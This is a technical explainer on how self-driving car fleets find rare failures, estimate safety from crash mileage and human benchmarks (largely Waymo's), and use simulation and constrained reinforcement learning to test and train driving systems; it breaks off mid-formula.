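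Developers can look for errors directly by comparing what the car detected with the output of a slower offline model, as Motional does with its driving logs. If a pedestrian disappears behind a tree and comes out again, the offline model can infer that the person was there throughout, and the car's failure to detect them becomes a training example. This method could catch the cyclist at dusk without any braking, takeover or impact, so it finds more of the missed objects that cause no such event than novelty detection does.

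The comparison also has limits. It needs a recording, and a large fleet that uploads only triggered clips will have no recording of the cyclist. Both models depend on the same sensors and may share mistakes from their training data. A car can also detect everything correctly and still do the wrong thing, like the robotaxis that outside cameras recorded passing stopped school buses.

A program with a fixed list of object types can mislabel an event even when the fleet has recorded it. In the talk *How to Unlock Insights and Enable Discovery*, Mozley, an engineer at the British self-driving company Wayve, shows a cyclist falling in front of a car. A standard program labelled her as road furniture once she was on the ground. Mozley proposes converting images and sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar. An engineer can then search for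 "a person falling off a bicycle" without training a detector for falls. Someone still has to think of the search, although grouping similar embeddings can bring up scenes that nobody searched for.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems and receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, has automated some of that thinking. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an AI agent that examines a model's failures and guesses at a cause. In one example, it guesses that the model misses partly hidden pedestrians. Meteor then searches the recordings for "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", and runs the model on the clips it finds. If the model does much worse on these clips than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes them on for training.

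The check matters because an average can hide a consistent failure. If one scene in a million shows a fallen motorcyclist and the model fails every time, its overall error rate rises by only 0.0001 percentage points. Meteor partly automates what Karpathy thought so hard to automate in 2021, but it starts from failures on training data, where a label already shows that the model was wrong. It also deliberately ignores one-off events, as Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes its target as failures that recur. Both articles give examples of Meteor but no failure rates from before and after its use.

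A company could also have people watch clips chosen at random, which needs no trigger and no guess about what might go wrong. But a ten-second clip at 30 miles an hour covers only a twelfth of a mile. If an event happens once in a million miles, reviewers would have to watch 12 million clips, on average, to see it once. At 30 seconds of review per clip, that would take 100,000 hours.

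## How long a rare failure stays hidden

A fault that appears once in a billion miles will probably not show up in a fleet's first 100 million, however well the company searches its recordings. A clean record only puts an upper bound on the fault's rate, and that bound falls slowly as the miles add up.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death, and let r be the true chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through all N miles without one is:

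(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

This chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. If the true rate were above 3/N, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a fleet would need:

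3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. When that estimate was made, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to measure a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone and would need other methods, such as producing rare failures in simulation.

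The required mileage also depends on whether one counts deaths, fatal crashes, or cars in fatal crashes. Driverless Future argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. Counting cars lowers it, because a fatal crash between two cars counts twice. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* estimates that a human-driven car is in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles, which would make the requirement about 168 million miles.

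Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. Its total three months earlier was just over 220 million, so its cars cover about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet drives 275 million miles in 16 months. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average driver.

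But The Argument counted two deaths in crashes involving Waymos by January 2026. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars, including a Waymo, stopped at a traffic light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and then another car hit him. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports a later death in Dallas. None of these descriptions suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include them because the figures for human drivers include similar cases.

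The 127 million miles that The Argument used included two fatal crashes, or about 1.6 per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the human rate of 1.8. But the 95% upper bound is about 5 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

### When the software changes

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system. Fleet learning keeps changing the system, and after each change it is less clear how much evidence the old miles provide about the current version.

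Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles without a death. It then releases a new version and drives another 25 million, about six weeks at Waymo's pace, again without a death. A simple way to combine the two periods is to give the old miles a weight w between 0 and 1:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

If the old miles count in full, the upper bound is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as RAND's rate for human drivers. The bound rises to 2 if they count half and to 12 if they count for nothing. Engineers can't determine the right weight from the crash record. They have to judge how much the release changed, which is hard with a retrained network because its behavior may change in situations where nobody intended it to.

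Waymo counts the miles of all its versions together. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power (the ability to detect a real difference), and that most of the miles are recent anyway. More than half date from after September 2025. Researchers have long pooled data this way for features such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers.

Pooling crashes across releases is a reasonable way to judge whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but a poor way to catch a bad release. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, there would be about five injury crashes in the first week instead of the expected three, which would barely change the pooled total of more than 180. After six weeks there would be about 32 instead of 16, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. But under either version,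 there would most likely be no serious-injury crashes in six weeks. Waymo relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

Expansion also weakens old evidence. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, reports that during early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for the places they drove was over 30% above that average.

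### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had if they had driven the same distance in the same places as its cars. It starts from police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries whether or not the person was in the Waymo.

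| Crashes with | Waymo | Human estimate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% | −85% to −97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% | −74% to −94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% | −64% to −92% |

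The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, a standard method for counts of rare events, to Waymo's crashes. They treat the human estimate as exact, so they cover chance in Waymo's counts but not errors in the benchmark.

There is enough data to show that Waymo has fewer injuries and airbag deployments than the benchmark predicts, and the difference is so large that this holds even for serious injuries. The data is too sparse for deaths, freeways and some types of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where the benchmark predicts 13, and chance could explain that difference. The benefit also varies by type of crash, from 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

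The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

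The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher on a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different harms and different years, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busier districts. A single percentage for the city should therefore be quoted with a description of what it counts.

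### Objections to the benchmark

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that about half of the driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human-driven crashes he compared, 28% of the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger aboard. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as crashes with an injury. The Argument adds that pedestrians and motorcyclists suffer most of the serious injuries on city streets.

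Another objection is that some crashes go unreported. Waymo has to report every injury crash, but police never hear of about 32% of those between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury count to compensate. That correction is national and may be wrong for particular cities. By a rough calculation, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% without the correction, instead of 82%. If passengers had been in every car and raised the injury count in the proportion that Jang's figures suggest, the reduction would be about 59%, which is still large.

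Critics also point out that average human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones. Waymo answers that these people are on the road now, and that it is measuring the change from the present. Waymo has no good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. The nearest substitute is an insurance study covering 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. One of its comparisons was with cars of recent model years. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 86% fewer property damage claims.

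Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five areas has much snow. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo, too. It publishes its crash list and mileage, so others can repeat the calculation, but IIHS could not calculate rates for any other operator because none released its mileage. Operators also supply the written accounts in the federal reports. Jang had a language model read those accounts. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only 7 of them.

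Waymo said in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is the estimate for human drivers minus Waymo's own count, so it is subject to every uncertainty in the benchmark. Together, the objections make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they are far from enough to explain all of it.

A fleet can have a good average record and still have a serious undiscovered fault. If a failure happens once in a billion miles on average, there is a 76% chance that it has not happened in 271 million miles.

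### What a lesson costs

A company can't repair a fault until someone notices it. Suppose one fault keeps causing harmful events, and that someone at the company notices each event and recognises the fault with probability p. The chance that event number k is the first one noticed is:

(1 − p)^(k−1) × p

If the company notices each event with probability p, then k, the number of events up to and including the first one it notices, averages 1/p. If it notices a quarter of the events, the first one it notices is on average the fourth. This average does not depend on fleet size. Events happen closer together in a larger fleet, so the company learns sooner, but on average just as many people have been hurt by then.

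More events follow while the company works on the repair:

cost of a lesson = 1/p + (events per week × weeks to repair)

Take a fault that causes harm once in 10 million miles, with p = 0.25 and a repair that takes six weeks.

| | 1 million miles a week | 20 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events per week | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average weeks until someone notices | 40 | 2 |
| Harmful events by then | 4 | 4 |
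| Further events during the repair | 0.6 | 12 |
| Total | 4.6 | 16 |

The larger fleet learns of the fault 38 weeks earlier but hurts more than three times as many people. Nearly all of the additional people are hurt after the fleet knows about the problem. It could avoid most of those 12 harmful events by keeping its cars out of the situation until the repair is ready. Both fleets benefit from learning, since the same fault left unrepaired would cause 100 harmful events in a billion miles.

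This simplified formula treats p as constant, but companies notice a crash with an airbag deployment far more reliably than a bruise that the victim never reports. A larger fleet may also raise p if more bystanders film its cars, or lower it if its reviewers can't keep up. One event may not be enough to recognise a pattern, and if the company needs three, the first term becomes 3/p. The formula also assumes that the repair works. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents involving robotaxis and stopped school buses came after the date on which Waymo said its fix was fully in place.

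### What near misses can tell

If a company learns only from harm, every lesson costs at least one harmful event, even when p is 1. Near misses can bring the cost below that. Suppose each harmful event comes with m near misses from the same fault, and the company notices each near miss with probability q. For every harmful event there are then, on average, p + m × q events that the company notices, so:

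harmful events up to the first noticed event = 1 / (p + m × q)

With p = 0.25 and 50 near misses for each harmful event, noticing 2% of the near misses lowers the average number of harmful events by the time a failure is noticed from 4 to 0.8. Noticing 20% lowers it to about 0.1, so about nine in ten failures would be noticed before they injured anyone. Better detection of near misses therefore protects people outside the car more than a larger fleet does.

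Companies miss some rare failures. NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on one media report of an incident in which nobody was hurt. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Near misses may also help to estimate how often crashes will happen before there are enough crashes to count. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from ordinary years, offers a way to do this. Suppose a car passes within one metre of a cyclist 100 times per million miles. Call y the amount by which a pass comes closer than one metre, so that y = 1 means contact. Under fairly general conditions, when the threshold is strict enough, such excesses approximately follow one family of curves:

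chance that the excess is greater than y = (1 + s × y / b)^(−1/s)

The parameter b sets the typical size of an excess, and s sets how quickly the chance of larger excesses falls. At s = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/b). Analysts fit b and s to the near misses, then calculate the chance at y = 1.

The answer is very sensitive to s. With b = 0.2 metres, the predicted number of collisions per million miles is:

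| s | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |

A sample of 100 near misses gives s only to within about 0.2 either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish these cases. A fleet can collect thousands, which narrows the range and makes the method useful for comparing two software versions, or two junctions, on a common kind of conflict.

The method assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process as near misses, and more data can't remove that assumption. If most close passes happen when the car detects the cyclist but leaves too little room, and collisions happen when it fails to detect the cyclist, we can learn little about collisions from the spread of close passes. The method also can't estimate the rate of a failure that has produced no near misses yet, or one whose near misses the sensors never registered.

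### A thousand rare faults

Suppose a system has a thousand different faults instead of one, each causing harm once per billion miles. Together they cause harm once per million miles. Finding and repairing one of them reduces the total rate of harm by 0.1%.

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about four harmful events a week. At first, nearly all of them would come from different faults. Even if the company noticed every event and repaired each fault immediately, halving the harm would take 500 events and about 700 million miles, or more than three years. Removing 90% of the harm would take 900 events and 11 years.

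These numbers depend on all the faults being equally common. If ten faults that each occur once in 20 million miles made up half the total, each would appear about once every five weeks, and ten repairs would halve the harm. Real faults probably vary in frequency, so early repairs bring quick gains, which then diminish.

Wentworth's *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a more pessimistic version. He argues that once engineers have fixed the simple problems, the remaining failures come from interactions between parts. If a system has 100 parts and any six can combine to cause a new problem, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur. If 30% of problems are of this kind, engineers could spend millions of hours fixing them one by one and make no visible difference. The trillion is too high because it counts the same six parts again in every order, but the roughly 1.2 billion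 distinct sets of six are still far too many to repair individually.

The argument holds only if the failures are spread fairly evenly across those sets. A commenter on the essay objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it. Wentworth replied that engineers with problems like that had hardly started on the long tail. After many more miles, Waymo's cars still failed in ways that take only a few words to describe, such as driving into a closed ramp or past a stopped school bus. This supports the commenter, although outsiders also notice simple, repeated failures most easily.

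The argument also assumes that each repair fixes one combination. This is truer of hand-written rules than of a trained network, which may improve on a whole group of situations after seeing a few examples. If each repair in the earlier example covered 20 related faults, fixing all thousand faults would take 50 repairs. General safeguards can help too. Wentworth himself points out that people have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when people haven't recognised what is in front of them.

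Leftover failures matter more when they can cause larger losses. Wentworth begins with a fire insurer whose rare claims are so large that its expected loss is infinite even if it prevents the common fires. Commenters pointed out that an insurer can't lose more than the value of everything it covers, and he agreed that most long-tail problems come from many bounded losses, with threats to humanity's survival the main exception. Road crashes fit the bounded case better. Waymo's injury record shows that repeated improvement can bring the common harms well below the human level while rare faults remain.

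A shared system can still have one very large loss. Wentworth's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that in August 2012 accidentally connected a generator of random test orders to the real market. The firm fixed the error in about 45 minutes, but by then it was ruined. In the cost formula, the loss was large despite the short repair time because the damage per minute was so high. A faulty update that reached every car at once could also do great damage before it was fixed.

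His insurer also loses warnings, because the medium-sized fires it prevents might have alerted it to larger dangers. Something similar can happen in a fleet that learns from near misses. The company first finds and repairs the faults that give many warnings, which leaves those that give few. As m × q approaches zero for the remaining faults, the number of people hurt before each fault is noticed rises back towards 1/p.

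## Producing dangerous failures in simulation

After a fleet records a near miss, engineers can use a simulator to find out what would have turned it into a crash. They can repeat the simulated crash thousands of times with small changes, without hurting anyone. They can also look for failures that have given no warning on the road.

### From a near miss to a crash

Suppose a pedestrian stepped out 25 metres ahead of a robotaxi, which braked and stopped 7 metres short. Turning the recording into a test takes four steps.

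1. Reconstruct the scene. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recorded camera images and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and places the pedestrian in it.
2. Let the candidate act. The simulator computes what the sensors would register, the candidate steers and brakes, and a model of the car's physics works out where it goes next. This cycle repeats many times a second.
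3. Let other road users respond. In a plain replay they repeat their recorded movements, so if the candidate brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive straight into it. More advanced simulators use models of drivers and pedestrians who react.
4. Vary the details, such as the car's speed or how long it takes to notice the pedestrian.

If the car slows by 6 metres per second every second once it brakes, the results are:

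| Speed | Brakes after 0.5 s | Brakes after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s (27 mph) | Stops 7 m short | Stops 1 m short |
| 14 m/s (31 mph) | Stops 1.7 m short | Hits at 8 m/s |
| 16 m/s (36 mph) | Hits at 7 m/s | Hits at 12 m/s |

Only the first result came from the real event. The others show how small a change would have made the car hit the pedestrian.

In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021), Wang, Amini and colleagues built such a simulator from about an hour and a half of recorded driving. It projected the recorded images into three dimensions, added virtual cars and rendered the view from wherever the policy had steered the car. The policy learned to overtake by trial and error, colliding only with virtual cars, and then drove a full-size car on a test track at about 15 kilometres an hour. Each simulated run had to end if the car strayed too far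 from the recorded path, because the rendered images got worse there.

### Why plain random simulation is slow

A table like the one above shows which conditions lead to a crash, but not how often they occur. To estimate a crash rate, engineers can draw speeds and timings at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, and count the crashes. With N runs and a chance p of a crash in each, the typical error as a fraction of the true rate is:

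relative error ≈ 1 / √(N × p)

Estimating a crash rate with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 simulated crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that takes 100 million runs. The estimate would then fall within 10% of the true rate only about two times in three, and raising that to 95% would take about 384 million runs. If each run needs ten seconds of computing, 100 million runs would keep one computer busy for 32 years. A thousand computers could finish in 12 days, but the company would need new runs for every new version of its system.

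### Making danger more common

Importance sampling, which reweights one policy's records to estimate how another would perform, works better in simulation because engineers set the probabilities and so know the weights exactly.

Suppose another car cuts in very closely in one run out of 100,000, and the candidate crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is one in a million. Engineers make the close cut-in happen in half of all runs, which is 50,000 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 2,000 runs they would expect 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes:

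estimated crash rate = (100 × 1/50,000) / 2,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

This takes 2,000 runs instead of 100 million, for about the same accuracy. But engineers have to know which situations are dangerous. If low sun causes another one-in-a-million crash, without any cut-in, the 2,000 runs will almost certainly not include it. The estimate will then be half the true total, and the calculated margin of error will be just as narrow.

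DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that searches for the region where failures are likely, concentrates the tests there, and then calculates a statistical limit on the failure probability.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to carry out this kind of search. The learner controls everything around the car, while the car's own software stays fixed. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the loop:

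1. The learner chooses the next disturbance, such as a pedestrian's movement or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies it, and the car responds.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The learner receives a reward that favours failures and probable disturbances, and uses it to improve its next attempt.

The probabilities matter because a search that ignored them would find useless crashes. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. A crash that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is more useful to engineers than one that needs three independent disturbances of 1 in 100 each, which together have a probability of 1 in a million.

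Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They looked for the most likely ways aircraft could come dangerously close to each other and reported these to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than the earlier tree search and used less computation.

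A second version of the method suits a fleet that often updates its software. It runs the old and new systems side by side and looks for the most likely situation in which only the new one fails. Neither version of the method estimates the total failure rate, and a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### The 2023 *Nature* study

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learned search with importance sampling to find crashes and estimate their rate together. In their simulated traffic, other vehicles mostly behave as in recordings of human driving. At dangerous moments, a neural network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. After each crash, the network receives a penalty that is largest when the test produces that kind of crash too rarely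 compared with ordinary traffic, so it learns to cause such crashes more often. This makes the estimate less variable.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few informative moments get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest together. In an experiment on causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the same network trained on all the data made no progress.

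On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car crashed in about one in 6 million ordinary 400-metre runs. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 190 million ordinary runs but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic, or 2,100 times fewer. Crashes were about 20,000 times more frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by less than that because some crashes counted for much more than others, which makes an estimate less steady. The same traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining and made testing about 1,000 times faster, which is useful for a company that has to test one version after another.

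Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two empty test tracks while software fed it virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests.

The method produces estimates much faster, but the ordinary traffic used for comparison was itself a simulation built from driving records. The results show that the fast method agrees with the slow one, but not how well either matches real driving. The study also varied only vehicle movements and road shape, so weather, for example, could not cause a crash.

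### Simulators that generate the scene

The newest simulators can generate scenes that nobody recorded. They use a world model, a neural network trained largely on video to predict what the sensors would register next, given the car's actions.

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control how the car drives, where other road users are and how they behave, and can change the weather or the whole scene with a written instruction. One demonstration begins with a recorded encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues in generated images. Engineers can also test whether a car that gave way could safely have gone ahead. According to Waymo, the generated view stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one, where reconstructed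 scenes become unrealistic.

Genie 3 was trained on a huge variety of videos, so it can also simulate things Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo expects the model to help it expand to more markets.

Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no realism scores, failure rates or comparisons between generated scenes and results on the road. These omissions matter most for the rarest scenes. A generated elephant may look right on camera while its lidar data are wrong, and Waymo presumably has few real recordings to check the data against. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that a learned simulator can match its recordings and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded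 path. They recommend testing new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that the most direct way to measure a simulator's realism is to compare how the company's system drives in identical real and simulated scenarios. It reports an average realism score of 99.7%. But an average can be high even if the simulator is wrong in the few scenes that matter most. Those scenes are also the hardest to check. In the University of Toronto's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*, the company's founder, Raquel Urtasun, says that recreating dangerous scenarios for testing is practically impossible and ethically problematic.

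In *Ego2Flow*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the same driving model real camera images and matching images from simulated copies of six US cities, then compared the paths it planned. Even with the best of the six methods they compared for building the copies, the paths differed by 0.8 metres on average over five seconds, which can be enough to turn a near miss into a crash.

### Do simulated failures match real ones?

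A simulator can miss a failure that would happen on the road, which gives engineers false confidence, or produce one that wouldn't, which sends them looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both. They drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They also tested in mixed reality, where the real car drove while software added virtual objects to its sensor data. One driving system used lidar and separate modules for detection and planning, and the other was a single network that turned camera images into steering. Neither system failed on an easy course in any setting, and the lidar system also had no failures in a new room. The results for the remaining cases are as follows.

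| Failed runs | Real | Simulated | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In total, the real car failed in 7 of 16 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 16. The totals are similar even though the simulator was wrong in every row. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference like 0 of 5 against 5 of 5.

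The lidar system's failures came from detection errors, because the real car stopped failing when the experimenters gave its planner the obstacles' true positions. The simulated sensor was too clean to produce those errors. Mixed reality kept the real sensor's flaws, which probably explains why it matched so well. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes the same approach with a full-size truck on a test track, where virtual pedestrians and drivers can behave recklessly without endangering anyone.

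A company choosing between two versions mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot policies, therefore checks whether a simulator preserves the policies' ranking and failure patterns. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real attempts. A simulator that gives 70% and 60% underestimates both but ranks them correctly, whereas one that gives 84% and 86% is closer to the real rates but ranks the worse policy first.

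### Correcting the simulator with field data

A simulator can produce only the failures that its models of people, sensors and rules allow. If its pedestrians never turn back halfway across a road, no sampling method will show how the car handles one who does. Running the simulator a billion times reduces random error but not the error caused by leaving out that behavior.

Fleet records can expose such gaps. After a near miss, engineers can run the software version that was driving through a simulated copy of the scene. If the software brakes in good time there, the simulator is missing whatever made it brake late in reality. Engineers should keep some of these events out of the data used to tune the simulator, so that they can check it on cases it wasn't fitted to. They also have to keep checking, because a retrained policy or a new sensor can make earlier comparisons irrelevant.

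Paired results can also correct an estimate directly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the simulator on scenes that a car has driven for real and on many more that it hasn't:

estimate = real average + b × (simulator's average on the extra scenes − simulator's average on the real drives)

The number b depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. Suppose 100 real drives average 3.0 hard brakings each, and the simulator gives an average of 2.5 for those drives and 2.8 for 10,000 others. If b is 1, the estimate is 3.0 + (2.8 − 2.5) = 3.3. The simulator counts too few brakings, but the error cancels if it undercounts by the same average amount in both sets.

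With plenty of simulated drives and a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, the company needs about a fifth as many real drives for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, it still needs three quarters as many. The method suits common events. If none of the real drives includes a crash, the company can't use them to check whether the simulator predicts crashes. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes need separate work.

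### What single-car tests miss

Most simulations put one car running the candidate policy among other road users and check whether it arrives safely. After a release, thousands of cars may run the same policy and react to each other. A car that brakes a little too hard may be safe, but if every car behind it does the same, each can slow more than the one in front, until traffic further back stops.

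Dong and colleagues built their simulated cities to study such effects. They gave each policy to every vehicle, or to about 30% of them, and scored the whole traffic system from 0 to 100 on delay, collisions, braking, stability and energy use. A simple rule-based controller that adjusts its speed to the car ahead scored 72. LEAD, the best of three learned policies, scored 54, although it does well in single-car tests. The gap was especially wide when a leading car suddenly slowed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means the cars behind lost less speed, the simple controller scored 0.52 and LEAD scored 0.15.

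The comparison favours the simple controller because it read the other vehicles' exact positions from the simulator, while LEAD had to work from sensor data. Even so, LEAD's results show that good single-car scores don't guarantee smooth traffic. Dong and colleagues cite one field experiment in which a single controlled car calmed stop-and-go traffic, and another in which commercial adaptive cruise control made speed disturbances grow.

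## Reinforcement learning that limits harm while it explores

In reinforcement learning, the learner has to try actions because nobody shows it the right one. It receives a reward for the action it took and no information about the others. A car that has always kept a three-second gap has no data on how traffic reacts to a two-second gap.

Safe exploration means learning by trial while limiting the harm done during the trials. The limit applies to every version of the policy that acts during learning, including the first. Developers run most trials in simulators, but simulators contain errors, so the policy needs further training on the real system. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, point out that even a policy trained for a long time in simulation needs this, because real use takes it outside the region where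 it is known to be safe.

### Putting a limit on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard description of a learning problem of this kind. It consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a limit on the total. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, write the problem in this form:

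maximise J_r(π) = average over drives of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

while keeping J_c(π) = average over drives of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and d is the budget. Because cost has its own limit, arriving sooner can't make up for extra crashes.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so it gives later steps less weight, including those where a crash happens. With γ = 0.99 and 60 decisions a second, a crash about eight seconds into a drive counts as 0.008 of a crash. Wendl and colleagues prove their results for discounted costs but add up costs without discounting in their experiments.

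The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit into a price, λ, that the policy pays for each unit of cost. The resulting score is known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy's score at the current price and updating the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

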